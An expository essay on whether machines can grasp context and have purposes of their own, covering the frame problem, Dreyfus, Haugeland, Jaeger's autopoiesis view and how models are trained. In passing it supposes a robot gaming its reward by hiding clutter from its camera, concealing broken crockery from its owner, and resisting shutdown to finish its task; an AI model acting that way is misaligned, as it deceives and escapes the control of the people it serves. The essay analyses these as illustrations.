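# Can machines acquire contextual understanding and purpose, and must motivation be specified or evolved?

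## The two questions and the terms they need

Two questions about machines recur in philosophy, biology and the study of artificial intelligence (AI). One is whether a machine can grasp what matters in a situation, including things nobody has mentioned. The other is whether a machine can have purposes of its own and, if so, whether they would come from designers who write them in, from evolution, or from training.

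Both questions arise with a household robot whose owner says "tidy up before the guests come" and leaves. The robot has to work out what counts as tidy in this house and for these guests. The dirty cups must go, the bowl of nuts should probably stay, and the half-finished jigsaw is a matter of judgement. Even if the robot gets all of this right, one may still ask whether the result matters to it in any sense, or only to the owner.

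Roboticists have faced the first question as a practical problem. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that learns where a particular person keeps things, since one person keeps shirts in a drawer, another on a shelf and a third in a closet. Some earlier systems needed a person to give a location for every object. TidyBot needs only a handful of examples, which a large language model (a program trained to predict text) turns into a general rule, such as putting light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. On a written test, the rules gave the right place for 91.2% of objects that the examples had not covered, and the physical robot put away 85.0% of the objects in its trials correctly. A machine can therefore learn part of what "tidy" means to a particular person, but TidyBot was given the task of putting away everything on the floor.

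*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the owner's instruction. In one of its simulated scenarios, the request names a visitor but not the refreshments. Household notes record, for example, that Alex usually has Sprite and Oreos, and stray belongings lie around the room. The best system earned 15.8% of the available score for hosting guests. In a narrower test, where the robot only had to touch the object that fitted a described need, the best system chose correctly 80% of the time. The planning software often gave suitable instructions, but errors in carrying them out left the robots stuck on single tasks. The low hosting score is therefore a poor measure of understanding alone, because clumsy gripping accounts for much of it.

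### Understanding, purpose and the words between them

*Contextual understanding* means picking out what matters in a situation, including what nobody has stated, and acting accordingly. Its core is judging *relevance*, which is how a fact bears on the activity under way. For someone choosing snacks for a guest, the guest's nut allergy is relevant but the colour of the guest's car is not. A related difficulty, which philosophers and AI researchers call the *frame problem*, is how to state, or work out in time, which facts an action changes and which it leaves alone.

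*Purpose* is what a system or its behaviour is for, and it can exist with very little understanding. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a sponge larva that has only the precursor of a nervous system. It swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. It is natural to say that its swimming serves the larva, even though the larva has little understanding of context. The tidying robot, by contrast, may handle a good deal of context while everything it does serves somebody else.

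The two questions are still connected, because a fact is relevant to something that somebody is trying to do. A system with no purpose, not even one supplied by a user, would have no basis for treating the allergy as relevant and the colour of the car as irrelevant. Much of the dispute is about whether a purpose supplied by a user is enough.

Everyday speech treats several of this subject's terms as near synonyms, and arguments go wrong when the terms are confused. An *objective* is a quantity that designers choose and that training raises or lowers. *Autonomous Planning Based on Spatial Concepts to Tidy Up Home Environments* (2020), a paper on service robots, shows how a designer can make a loose word precise enough for a machine to work on. It defines tidying as moving objects from "wrong" positions to their appropriate places. A position is wrong if it differs from the object's typical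 tidied one, and the robot should ask the user when the place is unclear. A designer could easily turn that definition into a number for training to reduce, such as the count of objects out of place, which would include the jigsaw along with any other clutter.

A *reward* is the number that a reinforcement learning system receives after acting. The robot might get one point for each object that lands in the right place, and training would use the points to make some actions more likely. The objective is usually the total reward that the system can expect to collect. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a robot trained this way need not want points, because reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines inside the system recognise trash, seek it out and put it away, and those routines need not include a pursuit of reward. In slides on reward in natural agents,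 de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on reward, and one quantity may not meet both: reward should supply the signals for updating, and it should also be what the agent tries to achieve.

A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends toward across changed circumstances, so we can identify it by changing them. Someone might jam the drawer, for example, or carry the cups back to the table. If the robot finds another place for the cutlery and fetches the cups again, its goal is tidiness or something close to it. If it repeats the same arm movements over an empty table, it has a routine and no such goal. If it pushes everything under the sofa, out of its camera's sight, its goal was a clear view of the floor. The reward used in training did not distinguish that from a tidy room.

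A *motive* is an internal state that moves a system toward a goal and can compete with other such states. Chai and Railton discuss a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, periodically checks the dust level and switches itself on or off accordingly. They see little reason to deny that it is an agent to some degree, as long as one keeps its limits in view. If it also had a battery reading that sent it back to the charger, that state could compete with the dust reading. By the undemanding definition above, the vacuum would then have rudimentary motives. A critic will object that engineers put both states there to serve the vacuum's owners.

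That objection concerns purpose, which is *borrowed* if it comes from a user or designer and *intrinsic* if it belongs to the system. According to Chai and Railton, people for now set the ends of most AI agents, as a passenger does by naming a destination, and the agent is free to choose its plans and sub-goals. Humans and other animals also form and revise their ends. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) allow for the same distinction in a formal setting, where goals can be the subjective desires of the agent or of its designer. A robot that fetches the cups three times clearly has a goal, but the purpose may be entirely its owner's.

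### How a current system comes by its behaviour

Nobody writes the behaviour of a current AI system line by line. In a short post on its *persona selection model*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes AI assistants as "grown" through training. The same holds for the more capable household robots. In the systems Mao and colleagues tested, a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did the planning, and in some versions a second model, trained on recorded demonstrations, moved the arms.

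A model of this kind is a neural network: layers of simple processing units, with a number, or *weight*, for the strength of each connection between them. In *pretraining*, developers train the network to predict a large body of human text and other data. Take the sentence "she put the dirty cups in the dishwasher". The network receives everything except the last word and gives "dishwasher" a probability of, say, 0.2. A standard formula turns this into an error, the negative logarithm of the probability, which comes to about 1.6 here and would be zero if the network had been certain. Calculus then yields a slope for every weight, that is, how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

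new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

This procedure is *gradient descent*. Each step changes the network very little, so the result comes from many repetitions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network comes to encode regularities such as what dishwashers are for because doing so reduces the error, without anyone entering them as facts.

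Human text is also full of people who want things. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants. Pretraining therefore produces some representation of human goals, even though no one has listed them. Representing a desire is different from having one, and the three researchers find it sensible to ascribe goals to a character in the text but fraught to ascribe them to the network that generates it.

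A second stage, post-training, makes the predictor useful. A large part of it is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces an answer and receives a score. The score may reflect human raters' preferences, or an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs. Training then adjusts the weights, again by small corrections, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Once the model is in use after training, its weights mostly stay fixed, though Chai and Railton mention newer methods that let a system adapt while it works. Developers add software that gives the model memory and tools, and users often state its goals in ordinary language, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. An instruction like "Tidy up before the guests come" is given only at this last stage, when the model already has whatever dispositions it acquired in training.

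### Natural selection, and three routes to a motive

Living things acquired their motives differently. *Natural selection* is the spread of heritable variants that leave more copies, with no one choosing them. It requires that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents in the features that vary, and that some variants leave more copies than others because of those features. Where these conditions hold over many generations, features that help with copying accumulate. Chai and Railton point out that even the earliest agents must have been able to secure what they needed to survive and reproduce, so it is no surprise that their descendants feel hunger and fear.

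Gradient descent does not meet these conditions. It corrects one network, which has no offspring, against a measure that people picked. Engineers could get closer to evolution by running a hundred robots with slightly different control programs, copying the programs of the ten tidiest with small random changes, and repeating the process. This would involve variation, inheritance and unequal copying, but it would be *breeding*, because people would decide which variants to copy. Natural selection would need something like programs that copied themselves from house to house and persisted wherever owners failed to delete them. It would favour the programs that spread best, whether or not they kept houses tidy.

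A motive may thus enter a system by three routes. It is *specified* if designers write it, as when an engineer programs the vacuum to return to its charger at 15% battery. It is *evolved* if selection among copies favours it. It is *learned* if training forms it without anyone having written it. If the tidying robot hid broken crockery from its owner, for example, that motive would be learned, because no programmer wrote it in and the robot has no ancestors that benefited from it. The common question of whether machine motivation must be specified or evolved leaves out the learned route, which most resembles how current models are made.

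Learning is a separate route to motivation from specification and evolution. Designers who choose a reward specify the objective but not the motive, since the robot that stuffs things under the sofa earned the same reward in training as one that tidies. What a model learns from human text does trace back to evolved creatures, so if it acquired something like a host's dread of embarrassment from novels, that dread would have a history in human evolution. But the network itself has no such history. Chai and Railton argue that this makes the growing autonomy of AI agents riskier, because selection favoured pro-social capacities and emotions in humans, whereas AI agents learn from human data without that pressure. The routes can also combine. In animals, evolution supplies signals such as pain and sweetness, and learning within a lifetime attaches motives to particular places, foods and companions.

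### The main views, and the place of consciousness

Participants in the dispute disagree about which part is hard. One long-standing argument is that nobody can write context down as facts and rules, because every rule about what matters needs another rule about when it applies. Another view, rooted in biology, is that only living things have purposes, because only they continuously produce the parts that keep them going (*self-maintenance*, or autopoiesis). Other philosophers hold that a trait's purpose is the effect that led selection to keep it, its *selected function*.

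The best-known position among engineers is the reward hypothesis of the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the total reward a system can expect. The hypothesis is contested even within the field. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list it among the field's dogmas, though they would treat it with nuance and discard the other two. Others accept that reward shapes motives but argue that the rewards themselves have to come from evolution. Another view is that motivation requires neither a designer nor a lineage, because training can produce goals that nobody wrote and that selection among copies did not shape.

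These positions lead to different expectations about whether an AI that never evolved would try to survive. People who think it might try point to *instrumental goals*, which a system pursues because they help it achieve many other goals. For example, a robot with the goal of tidying a room might try to stay on because it can't finish if someone switches it off.

None of this requires first settling whether machines are conscious. Goals, as defined above, depend on how behaviour responds when circumstances change, and motives depend on what an internal state does. Chai and Railton point to corporations, which pursue goals and follow or violate norms without a unified psyche. They leave open whether artificial agents would need consciousness to match the range of human problem-solving, and they see little reason at present to credit existing agents with felt experience. Some philosophers will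 reply that nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing. If "matter" means felt concern, they may well be right, and any argument that rests on felt concern has to address the question of consciousness directly. But an engineer could find out whether the robot would fetch the cups a third time, and which internal state sent it, without knowing whether the robot feels anything.

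## The argument that context cannot be written down

The oldest plan for making a machine understand context was to write down the facts about the world that it needed and the rules for using them. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted machines to reason in formal logic, described a difficulty with this plan and named it the frame problem. At first the problem was how to keep track of what an action leaves unchanged. Philosophers then found in it the wider problem of how anyone manages to think of the right things at the right time.

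### What stays the same

Suppose a robot's designers describe 50 actions and 100 facts that actions can change, such as where a cup is and whether the lamp is on. They write a rule for what each action does, so that moving a cup changes the cup's location. The robot cannot deduce from this rule that the lamp is still on afterwards, because the rule does not exclude the possibility that moving a cup switches off the lamp. The designers have to add a statement that it doesn't, and a similar statement for every other pairing of an action with a fact it leaves unchanged. There are 5,000 pairings of actions and facts, so if each action changes two facts, the designers need 4,900 of these statements.

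An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* shows the gap with only two actions. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. From one rule about painting and one about moving, a program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue.

People seem to rely on a single rule of thumb, that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Such a rule has to allow for exceptions that its writer never considered. Moving an object usually leaves its color unchanged, for example, but not if it is moved into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express a rule like this, because adding information there never cancels a conclusion. Logicians therefore built systems in which new information can overturn an old conclusion, but these had problems too. In the "Yale shooting problem" of 1987, someone loads a gun,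 waits, and fires it at a victim. A program that assumes as little change as possible cannot decide whether the gun stays loaded and the victim dies, or the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait and the victim lives, because neither outcome involves more change than the other.

Later methods avoid this result. Raymond Reiter developed one that uses a single rule for each fact: the fact holds after an action if the action brought it about, or if it held before and the action did not end it. This reduces the 5,000 statements to 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

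### Knowing what to ignore

Reiter's rules determine which facts persist, but not which facts a robot should think about. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, the cup's location changes, and so does the location of any spoon resting in it. The robot's database may also cover the room temperature, the date and the colour of the teapot, which stay the same. A simple robot could check every entry, but one with anything like human knowledge would face an enormous search each time it turned a motor. AI programs usually update only what the action directly concerns and leave everything else alone, which Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. A robot that follows this strategy will lose track of the spoon, because the action directly concerns only the cup.

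The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that AI had uncovered a deep problem about knowledge that generations of philosophers had missed. A robot has to ignore nearly everything it knows, but if it does so by checking whether each fact matters, it has already done the work that ignoring was supposed to save. Designers cannot decide beforehand what the robot can ignore either, because that depends on its task. If it takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, what matters is that tea can now go into the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, what matters is the patch of shelf that the cup was covering.

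The philosopher Jerry Fodor went further and held that there is no limit, fixed in advance, to what might turn out to be relevant. Fast retrieval does not solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a search engine can find, in a fraction of a second, every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone has to type the two words first. The puzzle is how a thinker would work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant to the question at hand.

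Engineers can fairly answer part of this argument by pointing out that people miss things too. A novice chess player, for example, often overlooks a consequence of what is in plain view on the board. A machine could therefore stop searching at some reasonable point and still do as well as people do. Fodor replied that somebody has to say where that point lies, and that a cut-off that usually keeps the right facts is already a judgement of relevance. He seems right about that, but his reply doesn't prove that engineers can't find such a cut-off.

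Some philosophers doubt that the wider puzzle should be called the frame problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophical objections "merely superficially related" to the original problem. The history supports him to the extent that solving the logical problem left the philosophical one unsolved. But whatever the philosophical problem is called, a household robot would still face it when trying to find the spoon.

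### Dreyfus on facts and needs

Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case that rules could never supply relevance. He taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, close to a leading AI laboratory, and set out his argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he examined researchers' attempts since the book to meet his objections.

Marvin Minsky, who headed the MIT laboratory, believed that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought that storing the facts was the easy part, because a program would still have to find the few that were relevant to its situation, and adding more facts would make that search harder.

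Minsky proposed organising facts by typical situation, in data structures he called frames. A frame for a child's birthday party would list what normally matters at such parties and fill in the likely details. To use the frame, the program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party, and to do that it must judge that the cake and presents are relevant and the carpet is not. If a second frame guides that judgement, the program must recognise when the second frame applies, which requires another judgement of relevance and so begins a regress.

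The lists would be incomplete in any case. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, its jockey and its past races, but occasionally the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Experienced bettors can see that such a fact matters, even though they had not listed it beforehand. Labelling each object with its function does not help either. Following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus argued that such a label is one more fact. "Hammers are for hammering" leaves out the nails, what the carpenter is building and the skill of using the tool.

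In Dreyfus's account, past experience shapes what stands out to people, so they do not go through a list of neutral facts to work out which are important. A teacher in a familiar classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners and attends to the chalk on the board. When the room gets too warm, the teacher feels drawn to open the windows. The teacher also takes it for granted that writing on the board has no effect on the windows, even if the words are "open windows".

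Dreyfus argued that experience can shape attention in this way only for a creature that needs something. A room can be too warm, for example, only for a body that can overheat. He found a model of the process in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied smell in rabbits. When a hungry rabbit sniffs around and finds food, the connections active in its brain grow stronger the more the food satisfies it. When it later meets a similar smell, the pattern of activity across its whole olfactory bulb (the brain region that first processes smells) reflects what such smells have meant for it before. The rabbit therefore does not first receive a neutral smell and then look up its significance.

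Dreyfus did not think putting a program into a body would be enough. Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting an internal description that had to be kept up to date. Dreyfus called this an important advance. But the robots reacted to a few fixed features of their surroundings and learned nothing, and he thought they avoided the problem of changing relevance. To find things significant in the way we do, he argued, a machine would need a cultural background and a model of a body very like ours, with its needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving. He thought such a project had no chance of succeeding in the real world.

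The regress is a powerful objection to any system that recognises situations only by consulting stated descriptions, but it does not show what recognition requires instead. Dreyfus's answer is a body with needs, which he supports separately with his descriptions of skilled activity and Freeman's work on rabbits. This evidence makes it plausible that relevance arises from need in animals, but does not rule out that relevance could arise in another way.

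### Whether understanding requires a stake

John Haugeland, the philosopher who gave rule-based AI the nickname "Good Old Fashioned AI", put the complaint more briefly when he said that computers do not care about anything. His version links contextual understanding to motivation. If only a being that cares about something can pick out what matters, then a machine without purposes of its own cannot understand context, however many facts it holds.

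The argument appears to be that a fact is relevant only in light of some concern, and a computer has no concerns, so no fact is relevant to a computer. Even if this is true, it is unclear how it applies to the tidying robot, whose job is to find what is relevant to its owner. A caterer who can eat anything still understands why a guest's peanut allergy matters and keeps peanuts away from that guest.

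A defender of Haugeland will answer that the caterer is a living person who has been ill and would hate to lose customers. That is true, and no example involving a human can show that a being with no stakes would understand. But the caterer's stakes supply two things, some knowledge of what illness is like and a motive to bother reading labels. Other people's reports can provide at least part of that knowledge, and designers or training might supply the motive. Neither obviously depends on having a life of one's own to protect.

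Having its own stakes can even direct a machine's attention to the wrong things. At the birthday party, a robot that cared about its battery would attend to the wall sockets and ignore the allergy. A wasp there has a lot at stake but understands nothing about the guests. Dreyfus therefore asked for needs like ours, so that things would show up for the machine as they do for human beings. That requires the machine's sense of what matters to match ours, and a machine might achieve this by tracking our concerns without having competing ones of its own.

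Borrowed stakes still have a weakness, because an instruction such as "Tidy up before the guests come" expresses only a tiny part of what the owner cares about. While tidying, the robot may come across an open private letter or a smell of gas, and the instruction covers neither. To act sensibly, the robot needs a broad and accurate picture of the owner's concerns and must be disposed to act on it in cases the instruction doesn't cover. If that disposition is all that "caring" means, a machine could care even if all its purposes were borrowed, but if caring means felt concern, the argument becomes one about consciousness.

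Haugeland's conclusion therefore does not follow from the premise that relevance depends on a concern. The premise does imply that understanding context requires some standard of what matters, rich enough to cover cases nobody foresaw. A thin borrowed purpose, such as a count of objects out of place, will not provide that standard.

### Small and large worlds

Biologists have a related argument based on the kind of world a machine deals with. It uses a distinction between small and large worlds that the statistician Leonard Savage drew in 1954. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes a small world as one in which every problem is well defined, with a starting state, a target state and a finite set of possible routes between them. Chess is an example. In a large world, information is scarce, often ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and an organism has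 to work out what its problem is before it can solve it.

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, holds that organisms live in large worlds and algorithms only in small ones. An algorithm's world, he argues, consists of its code, its formatted data and the computer it runs on, and people supplied all of these along with the target. The algorithm cannot go beyond what it was given, so the question of what is relevant never comes up for it. Trying to solve this by computation leads to another regress, because defining a search requires already having picked out the relevant aspects of the situation, which would itself require a search. Even a bacterium avoids this regress, because evolution has equipped it to tell food from poison. Jaeger made the same case with Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman in 2022. They attribute the difference to life itself, since living things keep themselves going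 and so some things matter to them.

Although every program is well defined as a computation, the situations in which people use it need not be. The tidying robot's camera delivers an exact grid of numbers, but whether the jigsaw counts as clutter is as vague for the robot as it is for a new lodger. Jaeger also writes that an algorithm has access to its entire world, with nothing hidden, but the robot cannot see behind the sofa. He could reply that the space behind the sofa is not part of the algorithm's world until a sensor registers it. His claim holds under that definition, but then we can't infer from it how well the robot will cope with the room.

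The bacterium raises a similar doubt. It has a limited set of receptors, each responding to certain chemicals. We could say that it lives in a small world of receptor states and its mechanisms happen to work well in a much larger one. Jaeger answers that the cell builds its receptors itself, whereas people provide a robot's sensors. This difference bears on whose purposes the equipment serves, but it does little to show that provided equipment cannot pick out what matters.

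Observation could count against some of Jaeger's claims. He lists seven ingredients of general intelligence and says algorithms are capable only of reasoning, problem-solving and certain kinds of learning. He thinks they cannot, among other things, use common sense or handle ambiguous situations. Tests of current models bear directly on those two claims, whatever one concludes about life and mattering.

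### What a trained network changes

Dreyfus and Minsky were arguing about systems in which people had written the facts and rules. A neural network trained on examples contains no such list. In Wu and colleagues' tidying robot, for instance, nobody programmed the language model to treat colour as the relevant feature of a person's clothes.

An operation called attention, which most current language models contain, shows how a network can weigh relevance without stated rules. Suppose that a text mentions a guest's allergy and the guest's blue car, and the model has reached a question about snacks. It computes a score for how strongly each earlier word should influence the processing of the current one. Say that "allergy" scores 3 while "blue" and "car" score 0. The model raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives about 20.1, 1 and 1, and then divides each result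 by their sum:

weight of "allergy" = 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.91

So 91% of the influence in this step comes from "allergy". If the question were about parking, the scores could favour "car". The scores are calculated using weights adjusted in training, and no one wrote a rule linking snacks to allergies. A real model combines many such steps, so a word with a large weight in one of them may not decide the answer.

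This weakens Dreyfus's regress argument. The regress arises when a system needs a description to tell it which description applies. A trained network responds to a situation without looking up a further rule. The computer does follow rules when it multiplies and adds, but they are rules for handling numbers, not guests or parties. A brain similarly follows the laws of chemistry, and nobody thinks that this starts a regress.

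Attention also changes how much work it takes to ignore irrelevant information. In its basic form, it compares each word of a text with every earlier one, which takes roughly half a million comparisons for 1,000 words. Modern chips make it practical to examine everything this way, but only if the material is already in front of the model. If the crucial fact is in a household note from last spring, the note has to be retrieved first, and that requires a sense of what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions philosophers who argue that the frame problem arises for networks as well, and they have a point when it comes to retrieval.

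Dreyfus anticipated much of this. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the two traditions in AI in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They defended Frank Rosenblatt, whose "perceptron" of the 1950s was an early network that learned to sort patterns. Research on such networks had nearly died out after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969. The brothers pointed out that the book's proofs covered only networks with a single layer. In their view, Rosenblatt's programme had never really been refuted and was viable again.

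Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest that common sense might consist of know-how, meaning knowing what to do in a vast number of particular cases. A child who plays with water, sand and blocks every day for years may learn how each typically behaves without acquiring any theory of physics. If so, attempts to state common sense as facts and rules will fail, but a device that learns from cases might acquire it. They add that a network's internal units need not stand for features a person could name.

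By 2007 Dreyfus allowed that a computer could model the changes of state in Freeman's rabbit brain. He added in a note that reinforcement learning could play a part. The rabbit would learn how much reward to expect along with the movements that lead to it. If the carrot turned out to be stuck, the expected reward would drop and the brain would switch to another action, such as dragging the carrot. Dreyfus thus accepted computation and learning from reward but rejected internal representations, which are states that stand for things in the world. He wrote that every attempt to solve the frame problem with them had so far failed. Current language models seem to count against that view. They appear to represent a good deal, including what the characters in a story want, and they weigh relevance without stated rules. Dreyfus had treated representations and explicit rules as parts of one failed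 approach, but it now seems possible for a system to have representations without explicit rules.

Dreyfus's case against writing common sense down by hand has held up well. His question about where significance comes from also still applies, in a changed form. Hunger determines what counts as success for Freeman's rabbit. A language model's success is measured first by how well it predicts human text and later by a score that people designed. It therefore gets its standard of relevance from people, who have bodies and needs, a possibility Dreyfus did not discuss in 2007. How much a model can acquire this way depends on how much of our know-how is in the text and scores. People write a great deal about allergies, for example, but perhaps very little about how hard to push a sticking drawer.

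Deployed networks also differ from Dreyfus's skilled teacher in how they change with experience. In Freeman's model, each new experience slightly alters the whole store of earlier ones, so a teacher whose papers once got soaked will treat an open window differently when it is cloudy. A deployed network's weights are mostly fixed, so it would need a written note about the soaked papers and would have to recognise, on a later cloudy day, that the note was relevant.

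## The view that purpose belongs only to living things

Jaeger's claim that things matter to a bacterium because it keeps itself going is part of a wider theory that only self-maintaining systems have purposes of their own. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this kind of self-production in the early 1970s and called it autopoiesis. The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio later developed it into an account of biological purpose, which others now apply to AI.

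### How a cell makes itself

Jaeger illustrates the idea with a single free-living cell, in which metabolism, protein folding and transport across the membrane depend on one another. Metabolism turns nutrients into large molecules such as proteins and membrane fats. A new protein is a chain of amino acids that can't work until it folds into a particular shape. It folds correctly only if the cell keeps the composition of its internal fluid within narrow limits, which the cell does by moving nutrients, salts and waste across its membrane. The proteins that move them are themselves products of metabolism and had to fold in the same fluid. If transport fails, the fluid's composition drifts out of range, new proteins misfold, and metabolism loses the enzymes it depends on.

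Theorists describe this arrangement in terms of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being consumed by it, as a riverbank channels water. An enzyme, for example, speeds up one chemical reaction among many possible ones and remains intact. In a cell, each constraint depends on others for its production and helps to produce others. This mutual dependence is called *organisational closure*. In *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) consider it a distinct kind of causation that any adequate explanation of living things must include. The cell needs a constant supply of matter and energy from outside, but it makes the equipment that puts them to use.

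*A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* reduces the idea to a model with three raw materials, S, T and U. A catalyst called STU joins S and T to make ST. Because STU breaks down and growth dilutes it, the system has to replace it by joining ST to U. That step needs another catalyst, SU, which also has to be replaced. If replacing each catalyst required a new one, the series would never end, so in the model STU also catalyses the production of SU. The system therefore makes all its own catalysts from raw materials supplied from outside.

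### A goal that nobody assigned

We usually explain a tool by its effect. A cup is on the shelf because it holds tea, and this explanation works because somebody wanted tea. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, argue that an organism's activity can be explained by its effects without anyone wanting them, because those effects help bring about the conditions for the organism's own existence. A transport protein keeps the cell's internal conditions steady, which allows the cell to make more transport proteins, so the protein is there partly because of what it does.

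The same dependence supplies a standard of success. A transport protein that lets salt leak in is working badly, judged by what the cell needs to survive. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) cites the anatomist Xavier Bichat's remark that rocks and planets do not fall ill. Jaeger holds that any organism's primary goal is to go on existing, and that no one gave it this goal.

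An agent must act on its surroundings as well as produce itself. A bacterium in sugary water tumbles until it happens to face more sugar, then swims forward. The sugar would be there without the bacterium, but it is food only for something whose metabolism can use it.

A candle flame also keeps itself going in a sense, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. But it builds none of the structures it relies on. Somebody made the wick, and the flame slowly destroys it. Mossio and Bich therefore hold that a circular process is not enough for purpose, and that the system must also produce its own constraints.

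A thermostat fails for a different reason. It regulates something, but it remains a thermostat when unplugged, whereas a cell that stops working soon falls apart. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, use this kind of difference to separate autopoiesis from the self-regulation studied by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. They argue that autopoiesis requires a system that produces itself and is inherently unstable. Soto and Sonnenschein exclude viruses as well, because a virus can do nothing without a host cell.

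### Why software is said to have only borrowed goals

To apply the theory to AI, Jaeger adds the premise that engineers deliberately separate software from hardware so that one machine can run any program. The design goes back to Alan Turing's imaginary machine, in which a head reads symbols from a tape and follows a table of rules. In the version closest to a modern computer, the tape holds both the rules and the data. The head carries out whatever rules are on the tape, but nothing on the tape builds or repairs the head.

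A cell has no such division. Its genes specify enzymes, and those enzymes copy and read the genes. The genes do not specify the folding that makes the enzymes work, because it depends on the environment of the whole cell. A comparable computer program would have to manufacture the chips it ran on and replace them as they decayed.

Jaeger argues that a program has no goal of its own because it does nothing to keep itself in existence. People can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how it performs. He accepts that programs can have purposes and can choose between tasks unaided, but insists that they always do so on behalf of whoever supplied their instructions, data and target. He applies this to language models too, since people gave them the task of completing text. He thinks giving a program a robot body would not change this, because people provide the body too. Soto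 and Sonnenschein agree, and they ask whether the system or its creator would judge if an AI's action had succeeded.

The argument is strong on self-maintenance, since no current AI model makes its own hardware, but it is weaker on where goals come from. "Imposed from outside" could mean that people supplied everything that went into the system, or that people chose its goal. Only the first is true of the robot that hides clutter under the sofa, since people supplied its reward and its camera but nobody wanted the clutter there. Hiding the clutter doesn't help keep the robot running either, so the robot doesn't clearly fit either side of Jaeger's contrast between organisms that serve themselves and tools that serve people.

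### Whether a computer could simulate a cell

Jaeger also holds that any computer simulation of a living system must remain incomplete. He relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who called whatever brings a process about, such as the enzyme behind a reaction, its efficient cause. Rosen called an organism "closed to efficient causation" because it makes all its efficient causes itself. In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen used category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them, to argue that no computable model can capture such a system.

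Chu and Ho reviewed Rosen's proof in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006) and concluded that it was wrong and that some of its central notions were ill defined. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), they identified two assumptions the proof depends on. One is that, for mechanisms, modelling a whole by analysing it is the exact reverse of modelling it by putting parts together. A. H. Louie, who defends Rosen, declared their criticism "null and void", and they examined his objections in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* (2007).

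Doubts also come from people sympathetic to the organisational view. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) called the status of Rosen's claim uncertain and controversial. They expressed closure in the lambda-calculus, a formal language in which functions can take other functions, or themselves, as input, and they thought this could lead to computer simulations of closure. *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra* reports a simulation based on Rosen's own diagram of an organism. In some runs the simulated system settled into a steady state, and in others it was active at first and then died out. Because the simulation included chance events, identical settings could occasionally produce either result.

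Rosen still has defenders. *Genealogies of organizational closure* argues that the attempted refutations are inconclusive, partly because one rival model is computable only if a computation may run for ever. But it is hard to see why a simulation of life should have to finish. A living cell doesn't reach a final answer, and an operating system also runs until somebody switches it off. Jaeger cannot easily use this defence, because his definition of an algorithm does not require it to halt.

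*Naturalizing relevance realization* offers a revised model in which the cell's milieu acts as a cause that belongs to the cell as a whole, not to any smaller set of its parts. This may well describe cells better than Rosen did, but it does not by itself show that computers cannot simulate them, since simulations often include properties of a whole system, such as temperature.

Rosen's proof is therefore too disputed to give the organisational view much support, but the view doesn't depend on it. Jaeger's point about hardware would stand even if Rosen were wrong, because a perfect simulation of a cell would still produce no actual protein. A correct proof would establish only that a computer cannot fully reproduce a cell. It would still be an open question whether a system has to reproduce a cell in order to have purposes.

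### A prediction about seven abilities

Part of Jaeger's case is easier to check. Of the seven marks of general intelligence on his list, Jaeger allows algorithms only reasoning, problem-solving and learning, and learning only where its content can be stated as propositions. He had argued earlier, in Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, that an organism needs all seven to get to know its world. The remaining four, he says, cannot be put into formal terms, however large the model or its training data:

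- using common-sense knowledge
- setting and adjusting one's own goals
- dealing with ambiguity and ill-defined situations
- creating new representations of what one has learned

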